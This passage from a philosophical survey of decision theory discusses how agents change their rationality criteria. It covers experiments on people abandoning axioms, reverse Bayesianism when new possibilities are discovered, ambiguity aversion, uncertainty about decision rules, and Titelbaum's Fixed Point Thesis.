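Much of the disagreement comes from which subjects the experimenters counted. If we count only those who endorsed the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the share of intentional violations in Bonn falls to 13% for dominance, about 44% for transitivity and 63% for branch independence. Someone who never accepted branch independence and violates it on purpose supports Allais's view, but she hasn't changed her criteria. Herweg and colleagues report that subjects had changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional violations, which is fewer than 50 of the 948 combinations.

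People can also become more consistent without any mention of an axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them which of their choices were inconsistent, and let them reconsider. On average, their new choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms. We would expect this if people reasoned as in the model of Savage's reply, where the axiom is not a premise. But it doesn't show whether the students accepted the axioms their new choices satisfied.

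### What counts as giving up an axiom?

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, dropping an axiom meant preferring to choose for oneself. They told subjects not to select a rule if it would sometimes fail to give them their favourite option. So a subject who dropped transitivity may have thought it nearly always holds and not wanted to bind herself in the remaining cases. Subjects also dealt with each conflict on a separate screen, and could drop a rule on one and keep it on the next. Someone who did this was making an exception, and it isn't clear that she had a new criterion.

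Another difficulty is that the subjects first endorsed the axioms in the abstract. A rule about coloured circles may seem obviously right because no counterexample comes to mind. A subject who drops the rule after seeing how it applies to real gambles may have changed her criteria, or she may have realised that she had never accepted a rule with those implications. The experiments can't show which happened, and the difference may not always be sharp. Slovic and Tversky's method doesn't rely on abstract endorsement, because it explains the axiom using particular gambles, but a subject persuaded this way has only agreed to apply the axiom to those gambles.

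Confusion may explain some rejections of independence, but it doesn't explain all of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants took a test of cognitive reflection, with questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores resolved 36% of their conflicts by changing their choices and 17% by dropping independence. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. People who dropped the axiom took 41 seconds to make their first click, compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. They may have been thinking harder, though they may also have been undecided or confused.

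Experimenter demand, subjects' tendency to do what they think the experimenter wants, could lead them to give up either the axiom or their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects read that their choices were inconsistent with a rule, which sounds like criticism. Herweg and colleagues called the rules "choice assistants" and reported only the choice each rule implied. Humphrey and Kruse's subjects were free to reject the argument they read, but each read only the argument against their own choices. If they had only been trying to please the experimenter, both arguments should have worked equally well. But 53% of those who read Savage's argument switched to satisfying independence, while 36% of those who read Allais's switched to his pattern. This makes a pure demand effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

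Unresolved conflicts are a problem for a theory of criteria change, because its two operations, adopting and dropping a criterion, always lead to preferences that obey the criteria the agent accepts. In more than a third of conflicts, Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects kept both an axiom and choices that violated it. Some of them were probably tired. In a version of the experiment that charged a dollar for choosing without the rule, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last. Others may have kept both deliberately. The economist Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues have argued that people can value a rule in general and still prefer to go against it in a particular case. A model of such people would have to allow preferences that violate accepted criteria.

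None of these experiments could have identified Tomas. His preferences were transitive when he stopped accepting transitivity, so Nielsen and Rehbeck would not have shown him a conflict to resolve. Herweg and colleagues would have let him withdraw his endorsement, but they classify anyone whose choices always satisfy an axiom as compatible with expected utility, whether or not that person endorses it. The data on revised axioms therefore come from people whose choices had already violated the axiom, and these people may be more inclined than others to find fault with it.

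It is also unclear how long any of these changes lasted. Nielsen and Rehbeck, Humphrey and Kruse, and Herweg and colleagues each tested their subjects in a single session of about 45 to 90 minutes. A subject who dropped independence at the end of the session might have accepted it again later that day. Savage, at least, still stood by his correction when he published it two years after the conference. Experimenters could find out whether other people's changes last by inviting them back a month later, asking again which axioms they accept, and giving them new gambles that test those axioms.

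## What happens to the criteria when new possibilities are discovered?

When Savage reconsidered his choices, he already knew every ticket and every prize. But people often have to revise their preferences because they discover a possibility they had never thought of. Decision theorists call such a discovery awareness growth. An agent's early preferences may have satisfied a consistency criterion only because she hadn't yet thought of the cases in which she would violate it.

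Suppose a gardener plants an unlabelled bulb. She has heard of only two kinds, tulips and daffodils, and gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Then a neighbour mentions a third kind, fritillaries.

### Nothing to condition on

Ordinary learning eliminates possibilities. On learning E, a Bayesian agent changes her probability for X to p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E), so X and E must already have probabilities. The gardener's two probabilities add up to 1 and leave nothing for fritillaries. She hadn't given fritillaries a probability of zero either. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would happily bet everything she owns against it. The gardener couldn't have considered such a bet. Generalised conditioning doesn't help, because its partition can contain only propositions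 she already has attitudes to.

An agent can reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. In one of Schipper's examples, someone draws balls from an urn and gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When she draws a green ball, she splits the last possibility into green, with 1/16, and "another new colour", with 3/16. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) develops a theory for agents who expect novelty in this way. But conditioning doesn't tell her how to divide the 1/4, so she needs another rule for that.

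### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which became a journal article in 2013. They define a state as something that specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

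An agent can also discover a link between a familiar act and a familiar consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, not knowing that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever. Karni and Vierø model such a link as one that the agent could conceive of but thought impossible. The agent can't come to believe in the link by conditioning, because conditioning never raises a probability from zero.

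Karni and Vierø assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility, including completeness, transitivity and independence, at every level of awareness. For a new consequence, two further axioms connect the levels:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old prizes, with known probabilities, stays the same.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same results in every new state, she ranks them as she ranked their old counterparts.

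They prove that if p and q are her old and new probabilities, then for any two old states s and t that she thought possible,

p(s) / p(t) = q(s) / q(t)

If the gardener gives the fritillary a probability of 0.2, the tulip's probability must drop to 0.6 and the daffodil's to 0.2 to keep their ratio at three to one. If she then learns that the bulb isn't a fritillary, ordinary conditioning returns these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because conditioning the new beliefs on the original possibilities recovers the old beliefs.

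The rule doesn't establish that 0.2 is the right probability for the fritillary. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't specify where an agent's first probabilities should come from either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, narrow the options by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent. Suppose a patient thinks that one drug never causes a rash and that another does so with a probability of 0.25. She then discovers that the first drug causes a rash in 20% of cases. Under the independence assumption, her new probabilities are 0.6 for no rash from either drug, 0.2 for a rash from the second only, 0.15 for the first only and 0.05 for both. The assumption fails if the results have a common cause. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected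 sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is.

A discovery may also rule out states previously considered possible. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a follow-up with the same main title, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2018) let a new consequence do this, so the ratios need to hold only among the remaining states.

Richard Bradley defends a parallel rule for probabilities and desirabilities together in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). On the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true, the agent's new attitudes should equal her old ones. For probabilities, this gives the same ratios as before. For desirabilities, it preserves differences. Suppose the gardener's desirabilities were −1 for a tulip and 3 for a daffodil, which average 0 when weighted by their probabilities, and that a fritillary now has a desirability of 8. If 0 still marks the average, a tulip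 must drop to −3 and a daffodil to 1:

0.6 × (−3) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 0

She likes the old flowers as much as before. Her prospects have improved, so each old flower now compares less well with what she can expect. A daffodil is still better than a tulip by 4.

### Counterexamples

Schipper lists Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson among the philosophers who have criticised reverse Bayesianism. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's cases, a woman sees her partner enter her best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late. She concludes that the two are probably having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for her, which hadn't occurred to her. It seems reasonable for her to become less confident that they are having an affair relative to their being just friends, but reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio of those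 two probabilities to stay the same.

A defender can reply that the agent is both becoming aware of a possibility and reconsidering her evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates these steps in a theory called extended Bayesianism, in which the agent first extends her beliefs by the ratio rule and then conditions. The party case fits this theory if she goes back to what she believed before the visit. Suppose she gave an affair a probability of 0.1 at that point, and a secret visit a probability of 0.27 if there was an affair and 0.01 if there wasn't. Seeing the visit raised the probability of an affair to 0.75. Now she adds the party to her earlier beliefs with a probability of 0.09, taken entirely from the 0.9 for "just friends". If planning a party makes a secret visit as likely as an affair does, conditioning on the visit gives the affair a probability of only about 0.45. Her present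 beliefs therefore violate the ratio rule, even though she followed it in extending her earlier ones.

This reply is too permissive if the agent may condition on anything, because any change in the ratios of possible states would then count as reverse Bayesianism followed by conditioning. For example, to make tulips and daffodils equally likely, a theorist could split the tulip state in three and have the gardener "learn" that two of the parts are false. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) limits what the agent may condition on. She splits each old state, divides its probability among the parts, and conditions on the states that are consistent with her having become aware of the new proposition.

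How someone becomes aware of a new possibility can also be evidence. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a contractor can reveal to a principal that costs may be higher than she had imagined. The contractor may have a motive for doing so, so the principal shouldn't automatically spread her beliefs over every new cost level. In this model, she has to preserve probability ratios only among the levels she can't rule out after considering the contractor's incentives.

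Mahtani's case doesn't depend on evidence, and seems harder to answer. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Suppose you give this person a probability of 0.2 of being the singer:

| Ratio you preserve | Bob | Other tenant | Landlord |
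|---|---|---|---|
| Bob to landlord | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Tenant to landlord | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Before the discovery, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equivalent for you, so each was as likely as "the landlord is singing". Afterwards, you can't preserve both ratios. You can apply the rule only once someone decides whether you have added a state beside "Bob" or split the old state "tenant", and your old beliefs don't settle this. A defender could say that the rule covers only cases in which the old states are clear. The gardener's case may be one, but the rule would then give less guidance about many ordinary discoveries.

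Schipper raises a different problem, for agents who are unsure of their own probabilities. Suppose the gardener is 90% confident that tulips and daffodils are equally likely, and gives 10% to the opinion that tulips are twice as likely. She acts on the opinion she trusts most. Then she learns that bulbs can carry a virus, and has to extend both opinions to cover it. Ten ways of extending the first seem equally good to her, so each gets 9%. She sees only one way of extending the second, so it keeps the full 10% and becomes the opinion she trusts most. She has followed the ratio rule at every step, but an observer would see her odds of a tulip against a daffodil move from 1:1 to 2:1.

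This result depends on her acting on a single opinion. If she averaged her opinions instead, the probability of a tulip would be about 0.517 both before and after the discovery. Schipper presents the case partly as a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism, suited to discoveries that give a person reason to distrust her earlier view as a whole.

### Testing the rule

According to Chakravarty and colleagues, Becker and colleagues found experimental evidence consistent with reverse Bayesianism. Ma and Schipper (*Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, 2017) instead tested the axiom of invariant risk preferences. They measured how much money participants considered as good as a lottery, then exposed them to unawareness in other lotteries. Schipper reports that the experiment gave no grounds to reject the axiom, but that the only surprises were extra outcomes in some lotteries.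 An extra outcome is unlikely to change someone's attitude to risk in the way a war or a first child might.

Chakravarty and colleagues cite a proof by Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid that the axiom follows from the consistency axioms together with those of expected utility. So if people's attitudes to risk changed with awareness, at least one of those other axioms would have to fail.

Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi doubt that choices can test the theory well. As Chakravarty and colleagues summarise the criticism, the theory does not uniquely predict which available act someone will choose after discovering a new consequence. Schipper answers that this problem comes from how Karni and Vierø construct their states, not from preserving ratios. Either way, an experimenter who observes only a few real choices, rather than bets on particular states, may learn little about the ratios.

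### Options nobody could list

In the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, a player can offer clay for wood now and wheat later, on condition that the other player doesn't block her. Such offers are unlimited, so nobody can rank them all in advance. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) proposes modeling games like this with CP-nets (conditional preference networks), which record preferences one feature at a time, along with the other features each preference depends on.

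The main example is a diner who prefers fish to soup and coffee to tea. She has never heard of turmeric until she eats a delicious soup that contains it. She now prefers soup to fish if there is turmeric, but still prefers fish if there isn't. Her preference for coffee doesn't depend on turmeric, so it doesn't change. Adding turmeric raises the number of possible meals from four to eight, but she needs only a few new statements to rank them.

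Mahtani's problem also arises in this example. The diner used to prefer fish to soup without qualification. Cadilhac and colleagues keep this as a preference for fish over soup without turmeric, which is reasonable because she had eaten no other kind. But if she had been eating turmeric for years without knowing it, her old preference would have been partly about soup with turmeric. A rule that keeps old preferences has to specify which of the new alternatives they were about.

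The vocabulary grows in this model while the criteria stay the same, as they do under Hansson's operation of adding an alternative. Strict preferences must be transitive and free of cycles, because Cadilhac and colleagues think that inconsistent preferences couldn't be used to predict anything. The model doesn't require completeness, and in the restaurant case it keeps only what the two tied rankings share, which is C ≻ A. A discovery can therefore disturb completeness more easily than the other criteria. For example, a player who had ranked every offer she could think of may have no view about where a new one belongs.

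### From expected utility to ambiguity aversion

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, describe a discovery that affects independence. Before it, their agent maximises expected utility. Afterwards, she may be averse to ambiguity, meaning that she dislikes bets whose probabilities she is unsure of. They represent her new preferences by maxmin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989. As *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) sets it out, the agent has a utility function u and a set C of probability functions, called priors, and values an act f by its expected utility under the least favourable prior:

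V(f) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))

Suppose the gardener can't settle on a probability for the fritillary. Her priors range from 0.1 to 0.4, and each divides the rest between tulip and daffodil three to one. If her prizes are in units of utility, she values bets on the bulb as follows:

| Ticket | Lowest probability of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 if it is a fritillary | 0.1 | 10 |
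| 100 if it isn't | 0.6 | 60 |
| Both tickets | 1 | 100 |

The gardener values the tickets at a total of 70 when she judges them separately, although together they pay 100 for sure. An expected-utility maximiser with a single probability p would value them at 100p and 100(1 − p), which add up to 100. If someone offers the gardener the tickets one at a time, at 11 and 61, and she judges each offer by itself, she turns both down and misses a guaranteed profit of 28.

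The independence axiom has failed. The gardener prefers a certain 20 to the fritillary ticket, which is worth 10 to her. Each of these can be mixed half and half with the ticket against the fritillary. The mixture of the two tickets pays 50 whatever grows. The mixture of the certain 20 and the ticket against pays 60 if the bulb isn't a fritillary and 10 if it is, so its value is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40. She prefers the first mixture, so mixing both options with the same ticket has reversed her preference.

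Her ranking no longer satisfies independence, but it still satisfies all of Karni and Vierø's other axioms for a new consequence. It is complete and transitive because every bet has a number as its value. It also satisfies awareness consistency, so she keeps all her old comparisons. If two bets pay the same on the fritillary, she ranks them by what they pay on the old flowers, and every prior gives those flowers the same relative probabilities.

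Dominiak and Tserenjigmid connect the old and new preferences with two conditions. Likelihood Consistency requires the relative likelihoods of the original states to stay the same, as they do for the gardener. Unambiguity Consistency requires the original states to remain unambiguous but allows the new ones to be ambiguous. If a state is unambiguous when it has the same probability under every prior, the gardener violates this second condition, since her probability for a tulip ranges from 0.45 to 0.675. Because the fritillary is the only new state and the probabilities must add up to 1, she could satisfy the condition only if the fritillary had a single probability too.

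The old states can be unambiguous while the new ones are ambiguous only if there are at least two new states. Suppose the neighbour also mentions snowflakes, and every prior assigns 0.6 to the tulip, 0.2 to the daffodil and 0.2 to the two new flowers together, with at least 0.05 for each. A bet of 100 on either new flower alone is worth 5, but a bet that covers both is worth 20, the same as a bet on the daffodil. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid interpret ambiguity aversion as a systematic preference for betting on old states rather than newly discovered ones.

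### Did the criteria change?

The gardener's preferences satisfied independence before she heard of fritillaries and violate it now. But a theorist can also say that she satisfied the axioms of maxmin expected utility throughout, so the criteria stayed fixed and the discovery was one more input to the model. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the common component is a sure payment, and they add that mixing two equally good acts never produces a worse one. Anyone who maximises expected utility meets both conditions, with a single prior in her set. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid extend their own theory in this direction by letting the agent start with several priors, and they call the resulting rule reverse full-Bayesianism.

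But theorists can choose among several weaker sets of criteria. Dominiak and Guerdjikova, in *Pessimism and optimism towards new discoveries*, give axioms both for agents who welcome the ambiguity a discovery brings and for agents who dislike it. If the gardener valued her tickets by the most favourable prior, they would be worth 40 and 90, and she would violate the condition about mixing. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, drop expected utility differently. Their agent has one probability for each state but needn't weigh prizes by it as expected utility requires, and the ratio rule still holds. Such an agent could give the fritillary a probability of 0.3, be very cautious about risk, and also value the tickets at 10 and 60.

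Ambiguity can also come before a discovery. In Asen Kochov's model, as Karni and Vierø describe it, an agent who knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete has several priors from the start and revises them as the picture becomes more precise.

A theorist who keeps removing axioms will eventually reach a set that fits both the old and the new preferences, so finding one is no evidence that the agent was following it all along. Better evidence would come from how the gardener would have bet, before she heard of fritillaries, on a bulb from a sack with an unknown mixture of tulips and daffodils. If she would have valued those bets by the worst case, she was never committed to independence and just had no occasion to violate it with the bulb she planted. If she would have settled on one probability even for the sack, and becomes cautious about such sacks only after hearing of fritillaries,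 then the way she evaluates bets has changed, along with the list of flowers she knows about.

Unambiguity Consistency excludes the second history because it requires the old states to stay unambiguous. The change that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid describe is therefore best understood as a change in which criteria her preferences satisfy, and fixed, weaker criteria are enough to model it. It resembles the wine lover's loss of completeness after advice to drink beer, except that here the input adds a possibility.

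Whether the criteria she accepts have changed is a separate question. Imagine three gardeners who all value the tickets at 10 and 60. One never accepted independence. Another accepts it, and when she notices that her valuations violate it, she will treat them as a mistake and settle on a single probability for the fritillary. The third accepted it until thinking about the fritillary convinced her that she didn't know enough to assign exact probabilities. Only the third has changed her criteria as Tomas did, and the set of priors doesn't distinguish her from the others. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking whether they accept independence, once before they hear of fritillaries and again after they see what their two valuations add up to.

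## Can a criterion of rationality be one of the agent's own attitudes?

The gardener who gave up independence after thinking about fritillaries changed her mind about what preferences should be like. If accepting a criterion is just having a certain belief or preference about one's own preferences, then she went through a content change in her attitudes about her preferences. A theorist could model it with the usual tools, without a separate theory of criteria change.

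### Preferences about preferences

A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but have a second-order preference to prefer abstaining. Richard Jeffrey discussed this kind of case in 1974. Haret and Wallner count it among the conflicts that preference revision should handle, and they treat the second-order preference as the input that takes priority. In 1977 Sen suggested that people can also rank whole preference rankings, for instance by how moral they are.

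A person could also rank preference relations by how consistent they are. On this proposal, Mira accepts transitivity because, of the 27 complete preference relations over three restaurants, she would rather have any of the 13 transitive ones than any of the other 14. Tomas gave up transitivity when he stopped caring whether his preferences were transitive. Each of them has a preference relation over these 27 relations, so Hansson's operations apply to Tomas's change just as they would to a change in his taste for Afghan food.

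Wanting to satisfy a criterion is different from accepting it. If a millionaire offered Mira a fortune to have cyclic preferences for a week, she might want to have them and still think them irrational. A careful person whose friends tell her to loosen up may wish she cared less about consistency, without doubting that her preferences ought to be consistent. So if a criterion is one of the agent's own attitudes, it seems more likely to be a belief about what rationality requires than a preference.

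### Credences in rival rules

Beliefs come in degrees, so an agent can be partly convinced of a criterion. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) explores the idea that decision theory should account for uncertainty about decision theory itself. The main rivals in the paper are causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news of having performed it would be.

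In one standard case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and smoking. Causal theory recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it, and evidential theory recommends against it. Many people side with causal theory here. Many side with evidential theory in another case, where a man could press a button that kills all psychopaths but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. An agent with some credence in each theory can hedge by giving more weight to the theory under which more is at stake. MacAskill argues that both reactions make rational sense if we take such uncertainty into account. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that an altruist should follow evidential theory even when she has significantly more credence in causal theory.

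The gardener's doubts about independence fit into a model of this kind. Suppose she is considering two rules for valuing a ticket that pays 100 if her bulb is a fritillary. Under expected utility, she would settle on a probability of 0.25, so the ticket would be worth 25. Under the worst-case rule, it would be worth 10, as before. She has a credence of 0.8 in expected utility and averages the two values:

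0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22

She therefore prefers the ticket to a certain 20. Then she learns that an expert she trusts has rejected independence. She thinks the probability of this was 0.2 if expected utility is the right rule and 0.6 if the worst-case rule is. By Bayes's rule, her credence in expected utility falls to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 4/7

and the value of the ticket falls to about 18.6. She now prefers the certain 20, although her opinions about bulbs and prizes are the same as before.

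Evidence about a criterion has reversed a choice, but several things stayed fixed:

- The gardener averages. If she had followed whichever rule she thought more likely, she would have chosen the ticket both times, because 4/7 is still more than half.
- Both rules value the ticket on the same scale. Without a common scale, there would be nothing to average.
- The average gives every option on a list a number, so she ranks the list completely and transitively, however little credence she has in completeness or transitivity. A rule that leaves two options unranked has no numbers to contribute.

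The model therefore suits the gardener's doubts about independence better than Tomas's doubts about transitivity. It also separates confidence in a criterion from compliance with it, since the gardener thinks independence is probably a requirement but still violates it. With her original credence of 0.8 in expected utility, she values the ticket against a fritillary at 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 60 = 72. She values the two tickets at a total of 94, although together they pay 100 for sure.

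### What the tortoise didn't infer

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a conclusion. The tortoise accepts the first two of these statements but not the last:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

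Achilles asks the tortoise to also accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and they go on like this without end. However many premises the tortoise accepts, he also needs a disposition to draw a conclusion from them, and another premise can't supply it.

James Dreier made a parallel argument about desires. Suppose Nora wants to catch a train and knows she must leave now to catch it, but this doesn't move her to leave. We could give her another desire, to take the means to her ends. Leaving now would be a means to satisfying that desire too, but Nora can want an end and be unmoved by the means, so she still doesn't leave. The requirement to take the means to one's ends can't be one more desire, because a desire moves someone to take the means to satisfying it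 only if she is already disposed to take the means to her ends.

The adoption problem, which Saul Kripke raised in lectures in the 1970s and Romina Padró later named, concerns basic rules of logic. Imagine a man who accepts that all ravens are black but never concludes of a particular raven that it is black. We tell him that every universal statement implies its instances. This is itself a universal statement, so he can't apply it to the one about ravens unless he can already make the kind of inference we are trying to teach him. Modus ponens, the inference from "if p, then q" and p to q, raises the same difficulty. Kripke was arguing against the idea that we can adopt a logic as we adopt a scientific hypothesis.

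One reply is that people can acquire a pattern of inference by training and imitation, much as they learn to swim. This seems right, and it means that even an agent's basic rules may change. But on this account the change comes from training and imitation, not from accepting a statement of the rule. Similarly, someone can reject a statement of a rule without giving up the rule. For example, a reader could be convinced by the apparent counterexample to modus ponens that Vann McGee published in 1985 and still go on using modus ponens.

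Unlike modus ponens, transitivity of preference can be adopted by an agent who doesn't already conform to it. Lena accepted that preferences should be transitive, noticed that hers weren't, and changed one of them. To do this she only had to apply a general claim to her own case and take the means to an end. Her acceptance of transitivity could therefore have been an ordinary belief, as long as those two abilities weren't just further beliefs or desires. The regress arguments show that some criteria can't be attitudes of the agent, but they leave open that many of the criteria in decision theory can be.

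They also reveal an ambiguity in "accepting a criterion", which can mean believing that rationality requires it or being disposed to reason by it. When Savage corrected his choice, he relied on a disposition and didn't need independence as a premise. Tomas might lose the belief but keep the disposition. If he discovers a Thai restaurant that he prefers to the Afghan one, he may automatically rank the Thai restaurant above the Bangladeshi one too.

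The belief still matters because, as Titelbaum points out in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, a requirement on how attitudes fit together often holds if and only if there is also a requirement to believe a particular proposition. Suppose a model allows an agent to have a credence of only 0.95 in "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal". It must also allow her to be up to 0.05 more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is.

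### A rule for choosing between rules

The gardener used averaging to settle a conflict between two rules, but she can also doubt averaging. The doubt matters because following the rule she thought more likely to be correct would have led her to a different choice. To resolve it she needs a further rule, which she can also doubt. Grüne-Yanoff raised the same kind of regress against Hansson's way of deriving criteria, though that regress involved preferences rather than beliefs.

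One response is to stop at some level, with a rule that binds the agent whatever she believes about it. The tortoise example gives this some support, since reasoning has to rest on something the agent uses and doesn't merely believe. But the choice of level looks arbitrary. If averaging binds the gardener even though she doubts it, it isn't clear why independence doesn't. A defender can reply that ordinary decision theory already stops at some level too, because it allows for uncertainty about the world but not about itself.

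The regress also supports a permanent top level less than it may seem to. An agent must hold some rule fixed whenever she revises another, but it needn't be the same rule every time. The gardener could use averaging to revise her view of independence this year, and another rule to revise her view of averaging next year.

Another response accepts doubt at every level and looks for convergence. Suppose the gardener, with her original credence of 0.8 in expected utility, is equally inclined to two ways of combining values. One is to average them. The other, more cautious, is to take the midpoint between the average and the lowest value. She has the same doubt at every level, and applies both rules again to the results from the level below:

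| Level | Ticket's value by averaging | Ticket's value by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 16 |
| 2 | 19 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 18.25 | 17.875 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both values approach 18. At level 1 the rules give different answers about whether the ticket is better than a certain 20, but from level 2 onwards both imply that it isn't. The gardener knows what to do without being certain of any rule. If the alternative were a certain 18, the rules would give different answers at every finite level, because averaging would always value the ticket at slightly more than 18 and the cautious rule would value it at slightly less. She could still work out the limit and conclude that the two options are equally good.

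The values are certain to converge if the following conditions hold:

- At each level, the agent gives credence to finitely many rules, and each of them assigns every option a value on a common scale.
- A small change in the values from one level makes only a small difference to the values at the next.
- The right way of dealing with uncertainty is the same at every level, so she divides her credence among the same rules each time.
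- When the values at one level differ, every rule at the next level gives a value strictly between the highest and the lowest.

If the two middle conditions fail, the range may stop shrinking before it reaches a single value. The agent can then continue through infinite levels, where the other conditions are enough to make the range eventually converge.

The last condition excludes rules that many people would want to take seriously. Suppose the gardener has a credence of 0.99 in averaging and 0.01 in always taking the lowest value. Averaging gives the ticket a value of 22 at level 1, and this value then loses 1% of its distance from 10 at each level. It falls below 20 at level 20 and approaches 10, so in the limit a 1% credence in the worst-case rule makes her as pessimistic as someone certain of it. If she also gives some credence to always taking the highest value, the range stays at 10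 to 25 at every level. Convergence removes the need for a highest rule, but it depends on conditions that an agent could also doubt, such as the requirement that every option have a value, which Tomas might reject.

The regress doesn't arise if nothing rationally governs a change in criteria. Perhaps reading about the coffee cups simply caused Tomas to stop accepting transitivity, as practice causes a pianist's fingers to move differently. This fits the training-based reply to the adoption problem. But a blow to the head could cause the same change in someone else, and we would want to say that only Tomas had a reason for it. A theorist can preserve this distinction by judging Tomas's change from outside, by a standard he need not have followed.

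### Are mistakes about rationality irrational?

Misleading evidence can usually make a false belief rational. Titelbaum's Fixed Point Thesis makes an exception for beliefs about what rationality requires. He argues that mistaken beliefs about these requirements are always irrational, at least when the truth about them is a priori, meaning that one can know it without evidence from experience.

The argument starts from a principle about akrasia, or going against one's own judgement: it is never fully rational to have an attitude and also believe that rationality forbids it in one's situation. It then proceeds as follows:

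1. Suppose rationality requires Mira to have attitude A, but permits her to believe that it forbids A.
2. If she has this belief together with A, she violates the principle about akrasia.
3. If she has this belief without A, she lacks an attitude that rationality requires.
4. Either way she is irrational in some respect, so rationality doesn't permit the belief after all.

The attitudes in Titelbaum's argument are beliefs and intentions, and A can be a combination of them. The argument seems to work equally well if A is a set of preferences.

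Titelbaum's thesis applies directly only to someone who believes that rationality forbids what it requires. Tomas thinks transitive preferences are optional, so if he is wrong, his mistake is milder. He can hold this belief and have transitive preferences without akrasia. Titelbaum extends the thesis to milder mistakes by arguing that any view that permitted them would have to permit the extreme ones in more extreme cases. If one persuasive teacher could make it rational to think transitivity optional, a thousand could presumably make it rational to think it forbidden. Someone who wanted to excuse Tomas could accept that evidence can make the first belief rational and deny that it can do the same for the second, but would then have to explain the difference.

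Titelbaum also argues that rules about evidence need exceptions. If you follow the rule "believe what authorities tell you", and an authority tells you that believing authorities is irrational, you end up with a belief that you consider irrational. Titelbaum's solution is to exempt everything that contradicts an a priori truth about rationality. Exempting only statements that contradict the rule itself isn't enough, because several rules can jointly lead to the same result.

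The hardest case for the thesis involves disagreement. Greg works out correctly that his evidence entails a certain answer, and a thousand better mathematicians tell him that it entails the opposite. The thesis implies that he would be irrational to believe them. Titelbaum admits that this feels preposterous, but thinks it feels that way because we overgeneralise from ordinary testimony. Another option is to treat the case as a dilemma in which every response is irrational in some way. The thesis allows this, since it doesn't imply that a fully rational response is always available.

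Brian Weatherson rejects the principle about akrasia. In his example, brilliant Kantian professors give Frances excellent evidence that lying is always wrong, and then a man with an axe asks her where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors about lying is equally a reason to follow their advice.

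Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, questions Titelbaum's explanation of why evidence can't mislead us about rationality. On that explanation, everyone has a priori justification for the truth about what rationality requires, and evidence from experience can never outweigh it. Field objects that recent defenders of a priori justification usually allow evidence to defeat it, and that the requirements aren't always obvious, especially if they depend on the details of a person's situation. These are good objections to the explanation, but the numbered argument doesn't rely on it. Field accepts that if we reject the thesis, we must allow that rationality sometimes makes conflicting demands, give up the principle about akrasia, or deny that the same requirements apply to everyone.

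Suppose the thesis is true. If transitivity is an a priori requirement, Tomas was irrational to conclude that preferences needn't be transitive, however convincing he found the coffee cups, and even though none of his preferences was at fault. If transitivity isn't a requirement, he corrected a mistake. Lena accepted transitivity because of the restaurant vouchers and rejected it because of the coffee cups, so one of her changes was irrational, but the thesis doesn't help her find out which. Titelbaum answers a similar complaint about disagreement by pointing out that a principle for people who have judged correctly needn't also give them a way to check whether they have.

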